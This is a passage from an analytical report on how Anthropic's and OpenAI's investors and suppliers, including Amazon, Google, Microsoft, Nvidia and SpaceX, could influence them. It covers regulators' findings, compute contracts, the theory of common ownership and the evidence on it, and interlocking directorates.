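Amazon and Google have no formal power to make Anthropic do anything. But Microsoft had no board seat at OpenAI either, and its influence came mainly from being OpenAI's only supplier of compute.

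### Two decisions from the CMA

The CMA examined Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024 and dropped both cases, for different reasons. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had neither votes nor a board seat. It had a right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, which the CMA thought could in principle give it influence. But other investors had similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.

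The CMA also looked at supply, where Anthropic appeared to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one company. It used Amazon as its primary cloud provider, sold Claude directly as well as through Amazon's and Google's platforms, and raised money from a range of investors. The supply and funding agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for any course of action. The companies' internal documents showed a great deal of contact between them, mostly on technical matters, but the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting commercial policy.

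Google's right to consult came from a side letter, a private agreement that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter in April 2024, and only because it was looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

In the Amazon case, the CMA did not decide whether there was influence, because the deal failed the size test. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not account for a quarter of the UK supply of any product or service. Otherwise, the CMA would have had to weigh Amazon's $4 billion investment and consultation rights of its own. It would also have had to weigh Amazon's right, if anyone tried to take control of Anthropic, to be told first and have a set period to make a counteroffer.

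The CMA found that Google lacked influence over Anthropic partly because Anthropic had a larger supplier in Amazon, but it never decided whether Amazon had influence.

Anthropic's size would probably not prevent a review of Amazon today. Parliament has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would exceed the threshold if British customers provided just half of one per cent of that. The CMA would still need a new merger to review, and Amazon could argue, as Microsoft did, that any influence it has over Anthropic is not new.

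### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The supply contracts have grown enormously since 2024. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's total commitments for compute and infrastructure at $895.4 billion. Four suppliers that also have a direct interest in rival models account for nearly half of that:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave | Rival models |
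|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract | Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract | Nova |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered | Its own models, and a stake in OpenAI |
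| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after an initial period | Grok |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. Sean calculates that these come to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic can afford this for now. In the third quarter of 2026, it had $17.0 billion in revenue and $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure costs, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

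The minimums weaken Anthropic's bargaining position, because it would still have to pay a supplier if it responded to poor treatment by taking its business elsewhere. But the minimums alone don't let the supplier threaten Anthropic. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, a ten-year lease that Alder could not cancel left Birch free to make its own decisions. How closely Anthropic's position resembles Birch's depends on when Google and Amazon can withdraw. Accounts of the contracts are less clear about that than about when Anthropic can withdraw.

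Both investors have also promised Anthropic more money on conditions. According to Zinner, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion until December 2030, subject to revenue targets and other conditions, though its purchase at the listing may have reduced that by as much as $10 billion. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it may recover when they fall due by withholding payments it owes Anthropic. Anthropic has so much cash that it could probably manage without any of this finance, but it would find it much harder to manage without the machines.

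Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through the cloud companies. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), the share was 48 per cent in the first half of the year, which implies about 40 per cent in the third quarter. Anthropic may therefore be getting less reliant on the marketplaces, though one quarter is weak evidence.

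The cloud providers keep a fee on each sale made through their marketplaces. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that they also have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on the platforms they run. Google sells Gemini to many of the same businesses that buy Claude, so if this information reached its sales staff, they could bid for a customer knowing what Anthropic charged. Anthropic also warns investors that the cloud providers may put their own need for compute, or that of other labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

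### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the lab that makes the Grok models. Musk has publicly attacked Claude, and *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) set that criticism beside the $120.5 billion that SpaceX could receive from Anthropic under a lease. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared filings from both companies, which confirm that the lease exists.

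Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had been unable to make the site work well with its other data centres for Grok. As of June, the rent was to be $1.25 billion a month, including space in a second data centre. By October, the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

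The contracts have initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose the first machines in April. This resembles the cancellation clause that gave Alder influence over Birch's decisions. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

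SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion in the third quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, that was about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of the computing, because short-term capacity costs more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, notes that SpaceX could end the arrangement before the replacement capacity arrives.

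If SpaceX cancelled, it would lose the 34.5 per cent of its quarterly revenue that came from Anthropic and would soon need another customer. But if other labs were queuing for machines, as SpaceX suggested, it could more credibly threaten to cancel. From early 2027, SpaceX may therefore have more immediate power over Anthropic than either of the investors with stakes worth well over $100 billion.

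### Whether several rival suppliers are better than one

Suppose a lab rents a quarter of its compute from each of four companies, and one of them threatens to withdraw unless the lab drops a product. If the other three have spare machines, they will want the business, and the lab can ignore the threat. If they have none, the lab loses a quarter of its capacity. That would hurt, but less than if Microsoft had withdrawn from OpenAI in 2023, when OpenAI would have lost all of its capacity.

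Anthropic is closer to the case without spare machines. Сизов (2026), in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini.

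This doesn't show that any supplier deliberately withheld machines. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in one quarter, and growth that fast would probably have caused a shortage anyway. But if a supplier did favour its own models during a shortage, it would be hard to detect.

Moving work between suppliers requires spare machines. It also takes engineering effort, because Amazon and Google each offer chips of their own design and software has to be adapted to each. Anthropic already uses both kinds, along with Nvidia's, so it has done much of that adaptation. Because its work is spread across suppliers, an outage in Google's data centres might stop Gemini without stopping all of Claude.

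Having several suppliers helps Anthropic less when they share the same incentives. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX could each sell more of their own models if Claude were slower or more expensive, and Microsoft could also sell more of OpenAI's. Competition law would forbid them from agreeing to disadvantage Anthropic, but each could separately decide to put its own needs first. Patience thinks that using several suppliers protects Anthropic but still leaves the big cloud providers with considerable influence over its costs.

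On the whole, Anthropic is freer with four rivals as suppliers than it would be with only one. It could probably refuse a demand from Google or Amazon about a particular product and survive the consequences. It would have more trouble resisting a general rise in compute prices, but so would a lab whose suppliers had no models of their own.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, studied what cloud providers gain from these partnerships short of control. For *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), FTC staff obtained confidential documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff pooled or anonymised their findings, so a term they describe may apply to only one of the three partnerships.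 They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The FTC staff found that the cloud providers had consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees, and that some could influence a lab through consultation or board seats. This goes a little further than the CMA's view of Google, but the two are compatible because the CMA asked whether Google's rights, taken together, could materially affect Anthropic's policy, while the FTC staff asked how the providers could influence the labs across three partnerships.

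They also described "circular spending", in which a lab agrees to spend a large part of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. The investor gets much of its money back as revenue and so risks less than the headline sum suggests. This described Anthropic better in its early years than it does now. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue, so investors must have been covering the shortfall. A year later, these costs equalled 55 per cent of its revenue, according to Zinner. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, far less than Anthropic's minimum purchases from each, so most of the money for those purchases will have to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.

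The FTC staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers or use several. Anthropic uses several, but its minimum commitments now run until 2033 with Google and 2036 with Amazon, which makes leaving either expensive.

The staff's last concern was that the cloud providers could use information from the partnerships to build competing products. The partnerships gave them access to details of models, development methods, finances and customers' use that other companies might not have. The staff raised this as something to watch and did not report that any provider had done so. Anthropic's own warning about price information, nearly two years later, suggests that the concern was reasonable.

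### What a silent stake does to Google's incentives

A shareholder without votes can't direct a company, but its shares still affect how it wants to treat that company. Economists call such a holding a silent financial interest. Let G be the profit that Google makes from its own business and A the profit that Anthropic makes. If Google cares about its total return, it will try to maximise

G + 0.134A

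Each dollar of profit that Google takes from Anthropic adds a dollar to G and lowers the value of Google's stake by 13.4 cents, so Google keeps a net 86.6 cents. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it gives Google's profit no weight. For each dollar Amazon takes from Anthropic, Amazon's stake loses 14.6 cents, or 23.6 cents if all its notes convert. Both companies' losses per dollar will fall as Anthropic issues shares to employees and others. Using the share count behind the $1.5 trillion valuation, Google's would be a little under 10 cents.

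On its own, then, the stake is a weak reason for Google to go easy on Anthropic. The commercial ties can be much stronger. Imagine that a customer pays $100 for Claude and that serving this customer takes $60 of compute, close to the share of revenue that compute took in the third quarter. Google's marketplace charges an invented fee of 10 per cent, and Google makes an invented profit of a third on the compute it rents out. If the customer leaves Claude, Google loses:

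| How Anthropic served the customer | Fall in Anthropic's profit | Google's loss on its stake | Google's lost fee | Google's lost compute profit | Google's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale, with compute from another company | $40 | $5.36 | $0 | $0 | $5.36 |
| Google's marketplace, with compute from another company | $30 | $4.02 | $10 | $0 | $14.02 |
| Google's marketplace, with Google compute bought above the minimum | $30 | $4.02 | $10 | $20 | $34.02 |
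| Google's marketplace, with Google compute that Anthropic must pay for anyway | $90 | $12.06 | $10 | $0 | $22.06 |

If Google wins the customer for Gemini and makes $40 on the sale, it gains in every case. The gain is almost $35 if Anthropic had been selling directly using someone else's machines, but only $6 if Google had been earning both a marketplace fee and extra rent. Google's sales staff still have a reason to compete, but in some cases it is weak.

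Google's calculation changes if it makes Claude worse for everyone, for example by delivering machines late, because many of the customers who leave will choose OpenAI or another lab. If one in four moves to Gemini, Google makes an average of $10 for every $100 sale that Anthropic loses. That is more than the $5.36 Google loses on a direct sale served from another company's machines, so its stake in Anthropic alone would not deter it. In the other three cases, Google would lose more than it gained.

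In this example, Anthropic's best protection against sabotage by Google is the money Google makes from sales of Claude. The minimum spending commitment weakens that protection, since Google collects rent on the committed machines whether or not Claude sells. Google would still want Anthropic to survive until 2033, because Anthropic couldn't pay the rent if it went bankrupt.

The formula assumes that Google's managers treat a gain on the stake like any other profit. Those who run Gemini may care only about Gemini, but senior executives can hardly ignore the $117 billion unrealised gain that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported on its stake.

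The stake matters more to people who want several developers so that one can expose another's misconduct. If a scandal halved Anthropic's share price from its price at listing, Google's holding would lose about $74 billion and Amazon's about $80 billion. Both companies know more about Anthropic's operations than most outsiders do, but would have a large financial reason to keep quiet. Gains for their own models might offset some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

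### Conflicts of interest, or the price of a new competitor

Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it opened its study. Lichtenberg reports that in November 2026 she told the news site Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Her case is strongest when the ties are considered together. Many suppliers own shares in a customer, and many shops sell a rival's goods, but Google does both and also sees Anthropic's prices, supplies the machines that Claude runs on, and sells Gemini to the same buyers. Anthropic concedes much of this, telling investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it finds the resulting conflicts hard to anticipate or mitigate fully.

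The companies' best reply is that without this money there might have been one fewer frontier developer. Anthropic was a young lab whose compute cost twice its revenue. It needed investors willing to cover years of losses, and the cloud companies had both the money and the computing hardware. On this view, there would have been no serious Claude in 2023 without ties to Google, so customers are better off because they can compare Claude with Gemini.

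The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, according to Mowshowitz. Amazon and Google had provided about $41 billion, so if the total includes their money, other investors had supplied roughly 70 per cent. Anthropic no longer needs Google as a shareholder to survive. It may still need Google's chips, but Google could rent them to Anthropic without owning a stake in it.

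In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. That November the US Justice Department proposed forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic as one of the remedies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and compete with larger rivals. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments. The court's remedies ruling in September 2025 left Google's stake in place.

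Google's stake was roughly 14 per cent, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026), and Google has invested billions more since the ruling. Selling the stake would have ended Google's reason to protect Anthropic's share price, including any reason to keep quiet about misconduct. But Google would still have had its supply contract and marketplace fees, and could still have seen Anthropic's prices. It would also have had less to lose from harming Claude. In the example above, when Anthropic sells through Google's marketplace using another company's machines, losing the sale costs Google $14.02 with the stake and $10 without it. Making Claude worse would earn Google $10, so without the stake it would break even.

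## Investors that own parts of several rival labs

Common ownership means that the same outside investor holds stakes in several competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI, with Amazon buying into OpenAI in 2026. Google owns part of Anthropic but not of OpenAI. Common ownership can matter even if no lab owns part of another, because an investor with shares in two labs gains little when one takes a customer from the other.

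### Who owns what

Some of these investors also compete with the labs they partly own. The percentages marked "about" are estimates, and the Chinese ones are older than the rest.

| Investor | Investments in rival labs | Its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23% of OpenAI, about 1–2% of Anthropic, bonds worth under 1% of Mistral | In development |
| Amazon | About 5% of OpenAI, 14.6% of Anthropic | Nova |
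| Nvidia | About 3.5% of OpenAI, about 2–3% of Anthropic, shares in SpaceX and Mistral | Nemotron, a minor line |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund | OpenAI, Anthropic and the lab that makes Grok | None |
| Lightspeed, a venture firm | About $25 billion of Anthropic, plus Mistral and the Grok lab | None |
| Vanguard and BlackRock, which run index funds | Roughly 5–10% each of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | None |
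| Alibaba | About 36% of Moonshot (2024), about 14% of MiniMax (2025), part of Zhipu | Qwen |
| Tencent | About 3% of MiniMax (2025), parts of Moonshot and Zhipu | Hunyuan |

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The round grew to about $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so investors in the round bought about 14 per cent of the company. If Microsoft bought little or nothing, its stake would have fallen from 27 per cent to about 23 per cent, which is also Siegler's estimate in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026). Amazon's $50 billion would have bought nearly 6 per cent at that valuation, but the Financial Times put its stake at about 5 per cent, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*.

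Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* describes a November 2025 deal in which the two companies agreed to invest in Anthropic and Anthropic agreed to buy computing capacity from both. Siegler estimated that the full investments would give Nvidia 2.6 per cent of Anthropic and Microsoft 1.3 per cent. Both companies have since bought more shares, while Anthropic has issued many more to others. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter.

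In China, investors that back several rival labs tend to own larger shares of them. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had invested about $800 million in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, for roughly 36 per cent of the company. If that stake carried proportional voting rights, it would usually have given Alibaba material influence under UK law, though later funding rounds have probably diluted it. Tencent also invested in Moonshot in 2024, and both Alibaba and Tencent had joined a 2023 funding round for Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The MiniMax percentages come from the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026. The Chinese state and the Communist Party also hold stakes in some labs, which raises a different problem.

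Index funds buy shares in every large listed company, so they own parts of most of the industry without picking individual companies. Their votes have the least influence where founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes in Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent in Meta, whereas no shareholder has comparable voting power in Microsoft.

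### Seven suppliers buy Anthropic shares

Anthropic announced that when it listed in November 2026, it also sold 313 million Class N shares privately for about $26 billion. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

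EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) notes that the seven buyers made separate commitments. Together they bought about 2.4 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves about $12.5 billion for the other four.

The sale slightly reduced AMD's and Google's hold over Anthropic. AMD had promised up to $5 billion in stages, as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and Google had attached conditions to its remaining $20 billion. At the listing, the two companies paid $12.5 billion of the promised money, and Anthropic can spend that cash whether or not it meets any further conditions. Broadcom's position is more complicated because it supplies equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on it, and now owns shares. Zinner points out that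 suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that the existence of these rights is not evidence that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

### Why a shared owner might soften competition

Suppose the invented labs Alder and Birch have no stakes in each other, but one fund owns a fifth of each. If Alder cut its prices and won some of Birch's customers, Alder would earn $40 million more and Birch would earn $100 million less. Much of the difference would go to customers through lower prices.

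Alder's other shareholders want the price cut. The fund doesn't, because it would gain $8 million on its Alder shares and lose $20 million on its Birch shares. If Alder's managers want to please all their shareholders, they will compromise by giving some weight to Birch's profit. With a weight of 0.2, they count Birch's $100 million loss as $20 million, which is less than Alder's $40 million gain, so they still cut prices. With any weight above 0.4, the weighted loss exceeds the gain and they leave prices alone.

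A fund that owns parts of several rivals can weaken competition between them without contacting their managers. The managers may know who owns their rivals, or the fund may put less effort into demanding aggressive competition. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more common ownership tied their managers' pay less closely to performance, which gives managers less reason to compete for customers.

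### An index that includes owners

The usual measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, squares each company's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal companies score 5,000. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a modified index that also takes account of who owns the companies:

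MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ wⱼₖ

wⱼₖ = (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) ÷ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- j and k stand for companies, and i for an investor.
- sⱼ and sₖ are the companies' percentage shares of the market.
- βᵢⱼ is the fraction of company j's profit that belongs to investor i, and βᵢₖ is the same investor's fraction of company k's.
- γᵢⱼ is investor i's fraction of the control over company j, often taken to equal its fraction of the votes.
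- wⱼₖ is the weight that j's managers give to a dollar of k's profit, when they count a dollar of their own company's profit as one.
- Σ means "add up", over companies or investors according to the letter beneath it.

When j and k are the same company, the weight is 1. If no investor owns parts of two companies, every other weight is 0 and the result is the ordinary index.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have half the market and five shareholders with 20 per cent each. The fund is a shareholder in both labs, and the others own shares in only one. If control follows ownership, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because only the fund has an interest in the other lab. The bottom is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so the weight is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 in each direction. Each lab's own term is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and each of the two cross terms is 50 × 50 × 0.2 = 500, so the index is 6,000.

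If the fund's shares carry no votes, Alder's other four shareholders have all the control and no interest in Birch. The top of the fraction falls to zero and the index returns to 5,000. Other arrangements give very different results:

| The fund's 20% of each lab | The other 80% of each lab | Weight on the rival's profit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in both labs | Four equal holders | 0.2 | 6,000 |
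| Votes in one lab only | Four equal holders | 0.2 in that lab, 0 in the other | 5,500 |
| No votes | Four equal holders | 0 | 5,000 |
| Votes in both labs | Thousands of tiny holders | Almost 1 | Almost 10,000 |

In the last row, the fund owns as much as before, yet the index rates the two labs as almost a monopoly because no other shareholder is large enough to count. This is hard to believe, since a manager would surely notice if thousands of small shareholders all wanted a price war.

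The formula can still give a rough idea of how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's overlapping investors might matter. Besides the stakes in the table, SoftBank owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI. OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about 26 per cent in the October 2025 recapitalisation, a stake that would now be about 22 per cent. If every OpenAI shareholder had votes in proportion to its stake, OpenAI's managers would value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at nearly 10 cents. Most of that comes from Amazon. If Amazon's and Google's shares had ordinary votes and Anthropic's founders had no special share, Anthropic's managers would value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at 25 to 30 cents.

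Under the actual voting rules, both numbers fall to about zero. The foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and has no stake in Anthropic, while holders of Class N shares have no say in Anthropic's board. The formula fails for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so if they had all the control, the formula would divide by zero. The theory assumes that whoever controls a company wants profit from somewhere, and Anthropic designed the Trust to have no such interest.

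### Airlines and breakfast cereal

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from American airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared ticket prices on thousands of routes from 2001 to 2014. The same few fund managers owned large parts of the main airlines, but the airlines flying each route, and the overlap among their owners, varied between routes and over time. Accounting for shared owners raised the concentration index by about 2,000 points on the average route, ten times the increase that American regulators then presumed likely to enhance market power in a merger. Fares rose when the overlap on a route rose. The paper estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners.

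The modified index is hard to interpret because it contains market shares as well as ownership. If an airline cuts its flights on a route, fares and market shares may change together even though nobody has traded any airline stock. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tried to avoid this problem by studying BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. That deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to any particular route, and fares rose more on the routes where it was expected to increase the overlap in ownership most.

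In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the parts of the index and found that its link with fares came from market shares, with no contribution from ownership and control. If they are right, the airline data provide little evidence about the effects of shared investors, though there could still be an effect in other industries.

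Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) avoided the index in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*. They used supermarket data to estimate how shoppers responded to cereal prices. They then calculated what each cereal must have cost to make if producers considered only their own profits, and what it must have cost if producers also gave weight to the profits of rivals with the same owners. Under the correct theory, the calculated costs should be unrelated to anything that affects only a company's pricing power. By this test, the producers behaved as though they considered only their own profits.

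In separate work, the same three economists calculated the average weight that common ownership implies large American companies give to a rival's profits. It rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to 0.7 in 2017. A company that valued a dollar of a rival's profit at 70 cents of its own would hardly compete. Large American companies do compete, which suggests that the formula overstates the influence of diversified shareholders.

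The evidence is therefore too weak to merge two labs in a count merely because the same funds own both.

### When the contest is over technology

Airlines and cereal makers compete largely on price. Frontier labs also compete on price, but they compete more on model quality, and the theory of common ownership makes no single prediction about how shared investors affect that kind of competition.

A shared owner might want its labs to do less research. If Alder and Birch each spend $10 billion and end up level, their common shareholders have paid $20 billion for nothing. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) found something similar among drug startups and their venture investors. Investors that owned competing startups withheld money from the one that had fallen behind or steered it towards other work. Drug startups resemble AI labs more than cereal makers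 do, since they also spend heavily on uncertain research in the hope of beating their rivals. For someone counting independent labs, this is a more serious danger than high prices, because a lab that loses its funding may stop competing.

The leading American labs have probably outgrown that danger. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic at the listing price (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Each stake is a little over 2 per cent of the company, so Anthropic could ignore either firm, while a young lab with one main backer couldn't ignore that backer.

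Shared ownership could also encourage research. When a lab publishes a discovery or loses an engineer to a competitor, its rivals benefit, and an investor who also owns shares in those rivals keeps some of that benefit. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) showed in a theoretical model that overlapping ownership can raise research spending when enough knowledge leaks between companies.

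Nvidia differs from an ordinary fund because it also sells equipment to the labs. Suppose it owns 3 per cent of Alder and 3 per cent of Birch, and each lab spends an extra $10 billion without gaining on the other. Nvidia's share of that cost, as an owner, is $0.6 billion. If the labs spend half the money on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia keeps 60 per cent of that as profit, it earns $6 billion from the sales. An investor like this would therefore prefer the labs to keep competing hard. Amazon has a similar interest. It announced in its first-quarter results for 2026 that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of its Trainium chips and Anthropic up to five.

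Shared investors also sometimes come into conflict with each other. Microsoft considered legal action over Amazon's deal with OpenAI, according to the Financial Times report relayed by 张. Amazon had made $35 billion of its investment conditional on milestones such as a stock market listing. After OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, Amazon paid in full, although OpenAI had met none of the milestones.

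The size of each stake also affects which lab an investor would prefer to win. If a dollar of profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon gains almost 10 cents through its shares, Microsoft loses more than 20 cents, and Nvidia gains or loses very little.

### Shared directors and observers

American law is stricter with people who sit on the boards of two rival companies than with investors who own shares in both. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations if each has more than a set amount of capital, surplus and undivided profits, which was $51.38 million in 2025. There are exemptions when their competing sales are small. Nobody has to prove that the arrangement raised prices. Section 7, which covers share purchases, applies only when a purchase is likely to harm competition, and it exempts shares bought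 solely as an investment.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI's non-profit until he left the latter in March 2023. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk alleged that Hoffman's holding both seats had broken section 8 of the Clayton Act. He also objected to Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive, attending OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer in 2024. OpenAI replied that both had left, so a court had nothing to stop.

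In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. They took no position on the facts, and their view of the law wasn't binding. They argued that a director's resignation doesn't automatically end a section 8 claim, since the company could appoint someone else later. They also argued that companies can't avoid the law by sending an observer in place of a director. An observer has no vote but hears the same discussions and reads the same papers. The court refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction that March.

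The agencies also hold that an investor can violate section 8 by appointing different people to the boards of two rivals, on the theory that both act for the same investor. This matters for venture firms, whose partners often take board seats, but much less for Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft at Anthropic, where their Class N shares don't elect directors.

### What investors can learn

An investor with stakes in two labs may see confidential information from both, even without a board seat, because private companies usually show their largest backers financial results and plans. Sam Altman stated in the Musk case that OpenAI had told investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. This safeguard is partial because it depends on what counts as passive and can't remove what an investor already knows.

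Investors may learn more about a lab from supply contracts than from their shareholdings. A company that orders chips years ahead has to tell the supplier how many it wants, when, and often what it needs them to do well. Amazon will know this about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could use such insight for their competing products. Amazon could keep the information from its Nova team, but neither lab could easily check that it had.

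Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, it has to publish its results, so its financial investors have less private information to pass to another lab. The listing doesn't change what the suppliers know about its technical plans.

### When one backer withdraws

Shared investors threaten rival labs' ability to survive separately more than their ability to decide separately. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied about $110 billion, or 90 per cent, of OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). All three had paid by October 2026, so they can't take that money back, but OpenAI is still exposed on the money it hopes to borrow.

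A planned data centre in Ohio shows how a backer's problems could spread to a lab. The site would have ten gigawatts of capacity and cost more than $500 billion, including chips. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a guarantee from Nvidia. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell 5 per cent. Over the next three weeks, nothing about OpenAI or the site changed. The proposal nevertheless shrank to less than $120 billion, covering half the site at first, because Nvidia's investors were worried about the risk, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*.

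A much larger fall in Nvidia's shares could end such guarantees. Other technology shares would probably fall at the same time, and that would also hurt SoftBank, which has $64.6 billion invested in OpenAI.

The same shock would affect Anthropic, but it has more money to absorb it. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months from the end of September 2026 were $70.7 billion. The cash it already held and the roughly $117 billion it kept from the listing and the private sale would cover those commitments more than three times over, before counting any revenue. So although the two labs share several backers, losing those backers would not necessarily bring down both.

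In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map ties of this kind among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that a local shock can spread through chokepoints to the whole system, and that public documents leave out private deals. Siegler's list *Collect Them All (AI Edition)* includes OpenAI as an investor in AMD, which now owns a little of Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore indirectly own a minute part of its main rival, though far too little to affect either lab.

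Chip supply is a more serious common weakness than finance. Anthropic could survive a dispute with any one chip designer, because it spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of all four, mostly in Taiwan. An earthquake or blockade there would cut the supply of new chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, even if they had no shareholders in common. Each lab could keep serving customers for a time on its existing machines, but none could expand as planned.

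## Labs that train on a rival's outputs
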